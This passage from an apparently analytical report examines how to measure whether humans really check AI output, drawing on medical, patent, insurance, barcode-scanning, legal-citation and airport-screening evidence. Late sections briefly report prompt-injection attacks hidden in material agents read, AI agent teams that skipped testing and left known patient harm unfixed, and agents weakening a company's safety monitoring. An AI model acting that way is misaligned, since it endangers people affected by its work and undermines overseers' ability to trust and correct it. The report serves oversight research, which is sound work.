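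A high override rate does not prove that review is careful. Reviewers who reject 40% of an AI's drafts may be alert, but the drafts are evidently poor, and people who reject drafts all day can start rejecting good ones out of habit. Asking reviewers for a reason with each override would help to distinguish bad drafts from bad judgement, provided that somebody checks a sample of the reasons.

### A judgement before and after the advice

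Acceptance rates are also flawed because they count cases where the reviewer would have reached the same answer alone. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI in medical diagnosis, argues that researchers who measure only agreement cannot tell whether the AI influenced anyone. The researchers ask doctors to record a judgement before seeing the AI's advice and a final judgement afterwards. The first judgement, the advice and the final judgement can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible patterns. These include automation bias, where a doctor who was right follows wrong advice, and the pattern where a doctor who was wrong rejects correct advice.

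They applied this method to four earlier experiments. Two of these had almost the same rate of agreement with the AI.

| | Knee scans (MRI) | Spine X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 12 | 7 |
| Images | 120 | 12 |
| Final judgements that agreed with the AI | 71% | 72% |
| Judgements that doctors changed after the advice | 6% | 24% |
| Rise in agreement, adjusted for chance | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The radiologists who read the knee scans mostly ignored the AI. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer far more often than they switched. They were right 79% of the time before they saw the AI's advice, and the AI was right 80% of the time. On a yes-or-no question, two independent judges with those records would agree on 67% of cases, because both would be right 63% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time. An auditor who saw only the 71% figure might have wrongly worried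 that the radiologists were deferring to the AI. The X-ray figures are rough because they come from only 84 judgements.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used a similar design with a longer gap. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and again two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of that threshold.

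In 67 of the 560 judgements made with AI, the expert moved to the AI's side of the line. This corrected 29 mistakes and turned 38 right answers into wrong ones. Yet the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI's help. An acceptance rate would not have shown the benefit or the harm.

The experts judged half of the images under a ten-second countdown. They made 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those cases rose from about 19 percentage points to 28 with the countdown. A count of harmful switches would have missed this effect of hurrying. The numbers are small. The experts also never repeated the task without AI, so some of the 67 switches may be ordinary variation in a task where experts often disagree with themselves and each other.

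Recording a reviewer's judgement both before and after they see the AI's takes time, because the reviewer has to do the work themselves first. An organisation could do it for a random sample of loan applications or medical images. It is less practical for code, since a reviewer can't write the change first. But a company that also uses an AI reviewer could hide the AI's verdict until the human reviewer has recorded one. The log would then show how often people change their minds, and later tests would show whether they were right to.

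### Waiting time and reading time

Yu and colleagues also measured the delay between the opening of a pull request and its review. The median rose from 3.9 hours in the first half of reviewers' records to 13.5 hours in the second, while comments fell. The pull requests were probably waiting in a longer queue, or agents were opening more of them when nobody was at work. A manager who mistook this delay for review time would conclude that people had started examining agents' code far more thoroughly.

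The delay is almost useless for judging how long reviewers spend reading. If they cut their active reading from 20 minutes to 10, a delay of 13.5 hours would shrink by about 1%, and ordinary variation in the queue would hide the change.

Patents are an extreme case. An application can take several years to get a final decision, but a US examiner spends only about 19 hours on it, or roughly 0.1% of two years.

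### Patent examiners with half the time

The best evidence that active review time matters comes from patent examination. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, Frakes and Wasserman studied more than a million US applications that examiners finished with between 2002 and 2012. The patent office sets the number of hours an examiner should spend on an application and cuts it by 10% to 15% with each promotion to a higher pay grade. An examiner who rises from one of the lowest grades to one of the highest has about half as much time for each application.

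Over that rise, the examiner's grant rate increased by as much as 10 to 19 percentage points. Examiners with less time also searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long to justify.

This evidence is stronger than a comparison of approval rates before and after a new AI model is introduced, because the applications did not get easier when an examiner was promoted. Supervisors usually assign applications at random within a field. Frakes and Wasserman also followed the same examiners over time, and some pay rises left the hours allotted per application unchanged, which helped them separate the effect of review time from other effects of promotion.

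Frakes and Wasserman also had an outside check on quality, which Yu and colleagues lacked. Inventors whose US patents came from examiners with less time were less likely to obtain a patent for the same invention in Europe and Japan, where the rules are similar and the offices spend more on each application. Frakes and Wasserman could therefore argue that the additional patents were weaker, and that examiners had not simply become less fussy.

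Hurry leads to approvals partly because the law requires examiners to grant an application unless they can find and explain a reason to refuse it. Code review has a similar bias, since a reviewer can approve a change with one click but has to explain an objection.

The patent study also suggests another explanation for the GitHub data. Earlier research had found that examiners grant more patents as they gain experience. When Frakes and Wasserman separated experience from allotted time, some of their results suggested that experience alone made examiners stricter, and that grants jumped when a promotion cut the time examiners were allotted. The GitHub reviewers may also have become busier as they gained experience. If so, overload could explain some of what looks like habit, and a lighter workload might restore some of their care.

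In written answers to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the patent office said that all examiners began to receive more time in October 2019, with the amount depending on features such as the application's length and number of claims. An organisation that reviews AI output could also vary review time with the size of the change, since a fixed 45 minutes would not suit both a one-line change and a thousand-line one.

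The pressure on examiners increased again in October 2025, when the USPTO began requiring them to meet 100% of their production goal, up from 95% (Datta and Shinbashi, 2026). The office calculates production by dividing the hours of credit an examiner earns by the hours worked. In a USPTO example, 72.7 hours of credit in 69 hours of work comes to 105%. An examiner who had only just met the old goal therefore has about 5% less time for each application. JD Supra's *2025 USPTO Recap* adds that supervisors must now review every formal decision letter, including those by experienced examiners.

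*As USPTO raises production goals, examiners' quality concerns grow* (Robertson, 2025) reports that some examiners expect quality to slip. This is a forecast by people who would benefit from easier goals, and a 5% cut is small compared with the halving that Frakes and Wasserman studied. The extra check by supervisors could offset the cut if supervisors have time to read what they sign.

### A second or so for each claim

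In March 2023 ProPublica and the Capitol Forum reported, citing internal documents, that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. If they did not match, the program marked the claim for denial and a company doctor signed the denial. A former Cigna doctor said that signing 50 denials took ten seconds.

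PXDX worked from a fixed list and was much simpler than current AI, but the doctors had the same job as other reviewers of automated output. The main difference is that approving the output meant refusing to pay a patient's bill.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said it created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody lost care.

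According to the reported figures, doctors spent 100 hours on 300,000 decisions. If a proper review took five minutes, reviewing them all would have taken 25,000 hours. Alan Muney, who helped create the system, told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more doctors.

Cigna's doctors received a monthly scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had handled. The company could have treated a very high total, such as one doctor's 121,000 denials in two months, as a sign that nobody was reviewing the claims. Instead, according to ProPublica, it used the scorecards to show doctors how quickly they had cleared cases.

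Appeals were a poor check on these decisions because Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal. If wrongly denied patients appealed at that rate, about 19 in 20 wrongful denials would never have been appealed.

The courts have not settled what happened. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that Cigna, in a motion to dismiss one of the lawsuits that followed, called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the suits misunderstood how the process worked. Bloomberg Government's *AI, Algorithm-Based Health Insurer Denials Pose New Legal Threat* reports that a federal judge in California let part of that case proceed in March 2025. The judge found that three of the six plaintiffs lacked standing because, by Cigna's account, the algorithm had never assessed their claims. Courthouse News notes that a ruling at this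 stage does not decide whether the allegations are true.

By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides plan to argue until March 2027 about whether the case can proceed as a class action. The trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

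### What a minimum reading time can rule out

An average of 1.2 seconds does not prove that doctors ignored every claim, since they could have studied a few closely and approved the rest in batches. But it limits how many they could have studied. The total was 360,000 seconds, enough for one minute on each of 6,000 claims, or 2% of them. In general, if the average review takes T minutes and a genuine one takes at least m, the share of genuine reviews cannot exceed

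T/m

This limit is useful only when the average is very low. At the payments company the average review takes 45 minutes, well above the ten-minute minimum, but reviewers could still be rushing many changes and spending much longer on others. To find out, the company would have to time each review and count those under ten minutes.

A company could set a minimum review time by timing engineers as they read code as fast as they can, without judging it. If nobody reads a line in less than two seconds, a 300-line change takes at least ten minutes to read. An approval after one minute then shows that the reviewer did not read the whole change in the review tool. The reviewer may have read it elsewhere or reviewed an earlier version the day before, so the company should ask before drawing a conclusion.

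Short approvals also limit how high the detection rate can be. Suppose reviewers approve 30% of all changes in less than the minimum time, and these contain errors as often as the rest. Then at least 30% of the changes with errors got through, so the detection rate is at most 70%, and managers who believed it was 80% were wrong. The assumption about errors may not hold, because reviewers may rush only the trivial changes. It is safer to do the calculation separately for each type of change, beginning with the most dangerous.

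No length of review proves the opposite. If a reviewer gives the work only a share a of their attention, the detection rate after x minutes in Lijo's model becomes

d = 1 − e^(−ax/t)

If t, the average time it takes to find an error, is five minutes, a 12-minute review catches 91% of errors when the reviewer pays full attention and 45% when the reviewer pays a quarter of that attention. Both reviews look the same in the log. A one-minute review catches at most 18%. The logged time therefore gives an upper limit on the share of errors caught, but no lower limit. Even the upper limit is too high for errors that the reviewer lacks the knowledge to recognise, because t is then effectively infinite.

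The minimum works best as a reason to investigate, since reviewers could easily game it if managers turned it into a rule.

### Separating the AI from the reviewers

An organisation can learn much more from the same logs if it assigns outputs to reviewers at random, as the patent office mostly does. The formula is ambiguous because p and d can both change over time. With random assignment, every reviewer faces the same error rate, so differences between reviewers in the same month must come from the reviewers.

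Suppose two groups each review 1,000 randomly assigned outputs. New reviewers override 98 and experienced ones override 51. An expert checks these overrides and finds that 80 and 33 of them, respectively, were justified. Since the AI's error rate is the same for both groups, the experienced reviewers catch 33 ÷ 80, or about 41%, as many errors as the new ones. This comparison doesn't require knowing the error rate, but it doesn't give either group's detection rate, because 80 catches could be 80% of 100 errors or 40% of 200. To measure detection rates, the organisation needs a known number of errors, such as planted ones.

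Random assignment does not help if all the reviewers get worse together. To detect this, the organisation could keep using an old model for a small random share of the work, without telling reviewers which model produced each output. The old model's error rate should stay about the same if the tasks stay similar. Suppose the overall override rate falls from 9.8% to 5.1% after a new model arrives. If reviewers still override 9.8% of the old model's outputs, the new model is probably better. If they override only 5.1% of those outputs too, the reviewers have become less likely to override work of similar quality.

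The team would need about 500 reviews of the old model's work before the change and 500 after it to have a good chance of telling those two rates apart. The old model's output would be somewhat worse, so the team should use it on tasks where a missed error does little harm. Reviewers may be careless in different ways on more dangerous tasks, but the comparison would at least show whether overrides fell because of the model or because of the people checking it.

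## Whether unverified handoffs and workarounds come before harm

A review log can show that nobody opened a change, though not how carefully somebody read it. If nobody opened it, the detection rate for that change was zero, however good or bad the AI was. Unverified handoffs and workarounds are therefore easier to interpret than acceptance rates, and more harm seems likely where people skip more checks. Researchers have tested part of that idea in hospitals, where nurses scan bar codes before they give drugs. The evidence on AI is newer, and most of it records how often people skip checks but not what happened afterwards.

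### What to divide by

In the month described earlier, nobody read 40 of the payments company's 400 changes, and six of those 40 had skipped a required review. Its unverified handoff rate was therefore 10% of all changes, and its workaround rate was 1.6% of the changes that required review. Neither rate measures how much risk the skipped checks add. If 2% of changes contain a serious error and review catches 90% of those errors, an average of 0.72 serious errors a month remain in the 360 reviewed changes and 0.12 in the six that skipped review. But people often skip review when they are rushing to fix something, and rushed changes may contain more errors. If each of the six had a 12% chance of containing a serious error, they would contain 0.72 on average, as many as remain in the 360 reviewed changes.

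When work changes hands several times, a company should count the items that nobody checked at any stage, as well as the unverified handoffs. Suppose AI-written market forecasts go from an analyst to a manager, then to a director and then to a client, and people skip the check half the time at each of the three handoffs. If each person skips at random, one forecast in eight reaches the client unchecked. If everyone skips the same forecasts, perhaps because short and tidy ones look safe, half reach the client unchecked. The unverified handoff rate is 50% in both cases.

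When asked how often they skip checks, staff give answers that differ from the logs because they report only what they regard as a breach. In a hospital case described in the trade magazine For The Record (2009), some staff didn't think their scanning shortcut affected safety, and others believed they were following the process correctly. Researchers also have trouble defining workarounds. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of earlier studies, sometimes had to use nurses' reasons for an action to determine whether it was a workaround. One of those studies described nurses who avoided reporting errors by redefining what an error was.

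### Fifteen ways around a scanner

Bar-code systems are meant to stop a nurse from giving the wrong drug or treating the wrong patient. The nurse scans the drug and the patient's wristband, and the computer compares both with the prescription. If something doesn't match, the computer alerts the nurse, who can override the alert by entering a reason.

Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008), in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, studied five US hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They watched nurses give drugs, interviewed staff, attended meetings, analysed how the process could fail and examined a month of override logs from four of the hospitals. They found 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes. Nurses overrode the barcode system for 10.3% of the drug doses they recorded and the patient check 4.2% of the time.

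The logs were a source for only three of the 15 types of workaround. Some nurses kept spare copies of patients' bar codes on doorframes, clipboards or their own belts and scanned those, so the log showed a correct scan of a patient who might have been in another room. Others gave a dose from several packets but scanned the same packet each time, so the computer never checked the rest. A hospital that relied on its logs would have counted all these scans as proper checks. Code review records have the same weakness, because they show a review even when the reviewer clicked "approve" without reading the change.

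The logs were more useful for finding causes. In 24,620 of the 31,772 drug overrides, nurses said that the bar code would not scan, without saying why. In another 5,062, the bar code was missing or unreadable, sometimes because a sticker reminding nurses to scan it covered it. Koppel and colleagues warn that these are the nurses' own explanations and do not measure how common each cause is. Even so, 93% of the reasons concerned scanning problems, so a manager should probably inspect the labels and scanners before criticising the nurses.

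The scanning did prevent mistakes. In one year, alerts at the four hospitals apparently led nurses to change the drug or the patient 23,828 times, or nearly four times for every 1,000 checks. A nurse who avoids the scan loses that protection. Koppel and colleagues did not measure how many errors the workarounds caused or whether they harmed any patients.

### Three times the odds of an error

A Dutch study, *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), tested the connection directly by examining 5,793 drug administrations to 1,230 hospital patients. Trained observers accompanied nurses on their rounds. So that the nurses would behave normally, the observers said they were there to monitor the distribution of medicines. The researchers then compared the observers' records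 with the prescriptions and with each ward's written procedures.

Nurses used a workaround for 66% of the doses. In a protocol published under the same title, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2017) had assumed a rate of 8% when calculating how many doses to observe. The observed rate is also far above the 10.3% in the American override logs. That comparison is rough because the hospitals and definitions differ, but observers clearly see a lot that logs don't record.

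The odds of an error were 3.06 times as high when the nurse used a workaround (95% confidence interval 2.49 to 3.78). The planned analysis adjusted for the hospital, the type of ward, the day and time of the round, the kind of drug, how the patient took it and how many drugs the patient was due.

Suppose nurses make an error in 5% of doses when they follow the procedure. With an odds ratio of 3.06, the error rate would be about 14% when they use a workaround. Out of 1,000 doses, the 660 with a workaround would include about 92 errors and the other 340 would include 17. A hospital that treated every workaround as an alarm would catch 84% of the errors but would also have 568 false alarms.

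The study can't show whether workarounds give early warning, because the observers recorded the workaround and the error for the same dose. A single cause may also produce both. If a patient is away for imaging, the nurse can neither scan the wristband nor give the drug, and 78% of the errors were missed doses. Some events may even have been counted as both, because the protocol gives a nurse forgetting a patient as an example of a workaround and includes departures from hospital procedure in its definition of an error. A separate odds ratio for unordered drugs (8% of the errors) and wrong doses (6%) would be a better test, because scanning is most directly meant to prevent these.

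Another Dutch study suggests that frequent skipped scans don't necessarily mean a system is failing. *Effect of automated unit dose dispensing with barcode scanning* followed six wards of a university hospital that began packing drugs centrally in single labelled doses and asked nurses to scan them. Potentially harmful errors fell from 44 in 1,490 administrations to five in 1,630, even though nurses scanned the patient's bar code only 13.6% of the time and the drug's 55.9% of the time. There was no comparison group, so something else may have contributed, but the packaging probably accounted for much of the improvement.

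The medication studies support a link between workarounds and errors, but they don't show how much warning a manager would get. Someone would still need to check whether wards where workarounds rise have more harmful errors in later months.

### When breaking the rule makes sense

Koppel and colleagues wrote that workarounds "may be beneficial, neutral, or dangerous". A nurse may give an urgently needed drug without scanning it, or let a patient sleep through an infusion rather than wake him to reach his wristband. A scanner taken into an isolation room can become contaminated, and a protective plastic bag can stop it from reading the bar code. In such cases the rule fits the work poorly, and following it might do more harm than working around it.

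The most useful clue is whether the person replaced the missing check with another one. Suppose three of the payments company's six workarounds were emergency repairs to a fault that was charging customers twice. The engineer on call released each repair at once, told the team and had a colleague review it the next morning. The other three came from a developer who used an administrator's account to meet a deadline and told nobody. All six count equally towards the 1.6%, but the first three suggest that the company needs an emergency procedure, and the others that it needs to restrict the account.

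A cluster of workarounds with the same cause also points to a bad rule or a bad tool. If most happen at night, when nobody is available to approve changes, the company could put a second engineer on call and see whether the workarounds stop. Changes to equipment and policy reduced several of the workarounds that Koppel and colleagues found.

The company can also measure the damage by going back each month to review six released changes that had skipped review. This would take four and a half hours a month and cover 72 changes a year. If these changes were no worse than others, the company would expect to find one or two serious errors, while at the 12% rate it would expect about nine. It would then know whether people were skipping review on safe or dangerous work.

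Sometimes a workaround becomes the official procedure. Koppel and colleagues suspected that this had already happened to some practices at the hospitals they studied, which would have excluded those practices from their count. Making a workaround official is sensible if somebody has shown that it is safe. Otherwise, management has approved the normalisation of deviance, and the workaround rate falls without any increase in checking. The company should therefore record every change to its review rules alongside the rate.

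### Permission prompts that never appear

The best figures on skipped checks in AI work come from Claude Code. In August 2026, Anthropic published several measures of how often users avoid permission prompts altogether, besides the 97% approval rate.

| What users did | Share | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Approved a permission prompt | 97% | Prompts shown |
| Wrote a rule letting some commands run without a prompt | 49.5% | Active command-line users, June 2026 |
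| Had ever switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands | 62% | Users |
| Began with permission checks switched off | 25% | Interactive sessions |

The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of these rules were very broad. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything.

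The approval rate leaves out actions taken with permission checks off. Suppose 100 sessions each involve 40 actions that would normally need permission, and 25 of the sessions run with the checks off. Users see 3,000 prompts and refuse 90 of them, while 1,000 actions go ahead without a prompt. If 75 sessions ran with the checks off, users would see 1,000 prompts and refuse 30. The approval rate would be 97% in both cases, even though the number of unprompted actions would have tripled.

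Anthropic offers these settings itself, so using them is a workaround only if the user's employer requires approval. Otherwise, it is a permitted unverified handoff. The settings may not reduce safety much, since people seem to approve many prompts out of habit. Anthropic reports that the software company Gusto adopted Anthropic's automated check because engineers tired of prompts were being pushed towards bypassing permission checks entirely, which suggests that the approval rule contributed to the pressure to bypass checks.

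These figures don't show whether the growth in skipped checks leads to harm. Anthropic compared harm under manual approval with harm under its automated check, but gave no rate for sessions with the checks off. The closest evidence is a test it commissioned from Trajectory Labs, which hid malicious instructions in material the agents would read. With the checks off, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against the newest Claude models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

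That is a roughly 200-fold difference between models running without checks. Anthropic was promoting its own product, the test covered only one kind of danger, and its designers had tuned the attacks against an older Claude model. Even if the true difference is much smaller, a company can't interpret a 25% bypass rate without knowing which model its staff are using.

### Invented cases in court

A lawyer who files an AI-written argument without looking up its citations has made an unverified handoff to the court. In 2023 a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm after they cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Charlotin's public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, has since collected similar cases from around the world. It held 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert,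 2026). Most of them involve people representing themselves (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*), so the total is a poor guide to how law firms behave.

An invented case in a filing is strong evidence that nobody checked, because anyone who searched for the case would have failed to find it. But it doesn't follow that unchecked filings usually contain invented cases. Courts could find 100 filings with invented cases if people filed 10,000 unchecked documents and 1% contained one, or if they filed 1,000 and 10% did. The database doesn't show which is true, because it leaves out unchecked filings whose citations happen to be correct.

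The count is also a lagging measure. Charlotin generally includes a case only once a court has found, or implied, that somebody relied on invented material. By then the person has filed the document, an opponent or the judge has noticed the problem, and the court has issued a decision, which Charlotin must then find.

The database's history shows this delay. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth, a total of 1,390, which leaves 944 from before 2026. But the database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). Even if cases arose in the rest of that December at the rate of 2026's busiest quarter, they would account for only about 80 of the 254 additional cases. Charlotin must have found most of the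 others later, so the counts for recent quarters will probably grow too, and some of the apparent decline may disappear.

Charlotin thinks the decline is real and mostly due to better AI models and tools. He also considers the number of cases relatively small. If he is right about the cause, the count may keep falling even as people check less. Looking up citations also doesn't catch some of the other mistakes Hicks describes, such as an AI-written argument that hurts the client without anyone noticing.

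For an earlier measure, a law firm could sample documents before filing them and record the share of citations that someone had opened and read. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions a new US court rule that gives some firms a reason to do this. It requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist and that the citations are accurate. Under such a rule, filing an unchecked citation becomes a workaround, although a lawyer's statement that they checked it is still a self-report.

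Courts are unusual in having an opponent who benefits from finding a mistake and a judge who publishes it. When an employee passes an unchecked AI-written forecast to a colleague, the colleague may assume that the sender has read it, and any error may stay inside the company. The court cases show that such handoffs can cause harm, but not how often they do so between colleagues. To find out, a company would have to reread a sample of what its staff pass on.

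### Teams of AI agents that tested less

Handoffs between AI agents are easier to study, because researchers can give one agent a job, give a team the same job and read the full record of both. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. The agents could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and cost.

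Each team had a manager agent that split the work into eight parts and eight coder agents that each built one part. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software built by teams than for software built by a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for the next two models and five points or less for the two weakest. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it would harm patients, or to fix it when they did notice.

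Across all five models, single agents' software caught about 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' software did. Srinivasan and colleagues then adjusted for what the agents had done.

| Adjusted for whether any agent… | Remaining gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | 24 |
| tested the whole system | 18 |
| also noticed the harm | 17 |
| also tried to fix it | 4 |

Missing tests account for about a quarter of the gap, and failure to attempt a fix accounts for more than half. These shares depend partly on the order in which the researchers made the adjustments. The researchers also told the Claude model that read the records how each run had turned out, which may have made it more likely to find lapses in the bad runs. If the result holds, counting skipped tests would miss most of the problem, because many teams' software was less safe for other reasons.

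Checking each handoff didn't reliably help either. In some versions of the experiment, a coder could not finish its part until a reviewer approved it, and some reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. These teams had no unverified handoffs between coder and reviewer, but their software was still often less safe than a single agent's. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the finished system and allowed to change any part of it.

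The results varied between tasks. When the agents built a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. On that task, the missing tests and fixes consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. Srinivasan and colleagues tested no models from other companies. Their work is good evidence that a team can behave less safely than its members would alone, but a company can't use it to predict the size of the difference in its own work.

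A company that uses teams of agents should therefore count the finished outputs that nobody tested as a whole, as well as the unchecked handoffs. At the payments company, the first measure would be the share of releases for which no person or agent had run a realistic payment from start to finish. The company should also record how many of the problems found in such end-to-end tests were fixed.

Even this count covers only what happens inside the company. Reid and colleagues warn that when agents from different organisations interact, failures can arise that no single organisation's controls can reach. The payments company can record what its agent sends to a bank's agent, but may never learn whether anyone at the bank checked it.

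Agents can also get around the safeguards meant to monitor them. In October 2026, OpenAI acknowledged cases of its own agents weakening the company's safety monitoring. A company should therefore keep its record of skipped checks where its agents cannot change it.

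## Whether planted errors measure the margin better than logs

Review logs cannot give the detection rate because they don't record how many errors were in the work. If someone deliberately plants 20 errors and reviewers catch 16, the detection rate for those errors is 80%. Supporters of this method think only a test with known answers can show how well people are checking.

Suppose reviewers on the team with 1,000 AI outputs a week used to catch 18 errors a week and now catch 12. The override rate in the log depends on both the AI's mistakes and the reviewers' care, so it can't show which has changed. If a test with planted errors shows that reviewers still catch 90% of errors, the AI made about 13 and one escaped. If they now catch 60%, the AI made 20 and eight escaped. Later tests and repairs can absorb ten escaped errors a week, so the safety margin is about nine errors in the first case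 and two in the second.

### How to plant an error

An organisation could estimate its detection rate as follows.

1. Collect realistic errors, preferably ones that got past reviewers before and that somebody found later.
2. Put them into a random selection of real outputs. Someone outside the review team keeps the list.
3. Let reviewers work as usual. Count a catch only when the reviewer identifies the planted error, because a reviewer may reject the output for some other reason.
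4. Block every output that contains a planted error until someone has removed it, whatever the reviewer decided. Then tell the reviewer.
5. Divide the catches by the number of planted errors, n. If the result is d, its standard error is √(d(1 − d)/n).

An expert who rereads approved work can also find what reviewers missed, so supporters go too far when they say that only a test with planted errors will do. But rereading is slow when errors are rare. At the payments company, where 2% of changes contain a serious error and reviewers catch 90% of those errors, about one approved change in 500 still contains one. An expert who spent 45 minutes on each change would need about 375 hours to find each missed error. Reviewers could check 20 changes with planted errors in 15 hours. However, rereading can find kinds of error that nobody thought to plant.

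### How many errors to plant

Twenty planted errors are enough to detect a collapse in reviewers' catch rate. Reviewers who catch 80% of errors will catch at least 12 of the 20 about 99% of the time, while reviewers who catch 33% will do so only about 1% of the time.

Twenty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate, though. If reviewers catch 16, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%. Even if they catch all 20, the arithmetic Lijo uses for clean audits gives 95% confidence only that the rate is above 86%.

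Small declines need much larger tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from d₁ to d₂ at the usual 5% significance level, an organisation needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [d₁(1 − d₁) + d₂(1 − d₂)] ÷ (d₁ − d₂)²

planted errors in each of the two periods it compares. The table applies this to the payments company, if it plants 20 errors a month, and to a company with 7,000 changes a month that plants errors in 2% of them.

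| Fall in detection rate | Planted errors per period | Time per period at 20 a month | Time per period at 140 a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 79 | 4 months | Under 3 weeks |
| 80% to 70% | 290 | 14½ months | 2 months |
| 80% to 75% | 1,091 | 4½ years | 8 months |

The payments company could learn within a month that its reviewers had stopped reading, but it would need almost two and a half years to confirm a fall from 80% to 70%. Its logs would probably show a change sooner. The company could sensibly plant a few errors every month to build a baseline, and many more when a log measure, such as the share of changes with a comment, sets off an alarm.

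### False bombs at the airport

Airports have the most experience with planted errors. While a screener looks at X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, the system adds a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to between 1% and 4% of them. The screener presses a button when something looks suspicious and learns at once whether the system planted the threat. Schwaninger and Wales, in *One year later*, trace the idea to at least 1964, when the psychologist Donald Broadbent discussed it for radar monitors and industrial inspection.

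In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed nearly 1.2 million false threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019. They compared the screeners' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their bags.

Screeners found the item in 79% of the covert tests. The odds of finding the real item rose by nearly half with each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on false threats. This is the best available evidence that planted errors measure something useful, because the scores predicted performance on a separate, more realistic test. But covert tests are also planted, so nobody knows how well either measure predicts whether screeners would detect an actual attacker.

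The false threats were also easier to find than the real items. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners thought about a third of the images looked unrealistic. Screeners may also have learned to recognise some images, since each type of machine had a library of only about 1,000 and the airport was sure of replacing only a tenth each year. Average scores rose over the four years, but the researchers could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or just more familiar with the images.

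A company that reuses its planted errors could fool itself in the same way. Suppose the team with 1,000 outputs a week catches 90% of the planted errors it has seen before but only 60% of real ones. If it catches 12 real errors, it will conclude that about one escaped, when eight did. New AI models may also make new kinds of mistake, so a company that changes models several times a year would have to replace its planted errors much more often than the airport did.

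Buser and colleagues also calculated how many false threats it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first impression. Decisions that affect someone's job ideally need 0.9, which took 357 images in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when scores had risen so much that screeners differed little. No screener saw that many images. At the payments company, each of the five reviewers would get about four planted errors a month, so reaching 100 would take two years. The company should therefore use the results to judge its review process, not to rank individuals.

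The airport's system also did not record a usable rate of false alarms. A screener could get a perfect score by stopping every bag, and a code reviewer could do the same by rejecting every change. Anyone who plants errors should also count how often reviewers reject sound work.

### Planting makes errors less rare

People are worse at finding things that seldom appear. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this in 2005, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites later studies that found the same weakness in trained radiologists and airport security staff. In a simulated baggage search described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the miss rate was four times as high when 1% of bags contained a target as when 50% did. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people searching for rare targets become less willing to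 report one, and they clear items faster and look at fewer objects in each picture.

This complicates the measurement because planting makes errors more common. If the payments company adds 20 planted errors to the eight real ones it gets each month, about 7% of changes will contain a serious error instead of 2%. Reviewers may notice and look harder, which would raise the detection rate above what it is without the test. This helps while the planting continues, because they look harder for real errors too. But if the company plants errors for only one month and measures a 90% detection rate, it can't assume that rate will last after the planting stops.

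An organisation shouldn't expect planted errors to improve review by much. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven ways of trying to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, and it also led to more false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserting known targets improved detection no more than having a second person check.

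The company could measure how much the test affects its reviewers by varying the number of planted errors from month to month. If the detection rate is much higher in months with many planted errors, the rate in an ordinary month is probably lower than the rate measured in the test.

### One dangerous command for each tester

Anthropic published the largest test of this kind on AI output in August 2026, when it made an automated check the default in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study was about. While they worked, Claude asked for permission to run commands, and at one point the vendor replaced the requested command with a clearly dangerous one. The vendor changed only the text on the screen, so approving it did no damage.

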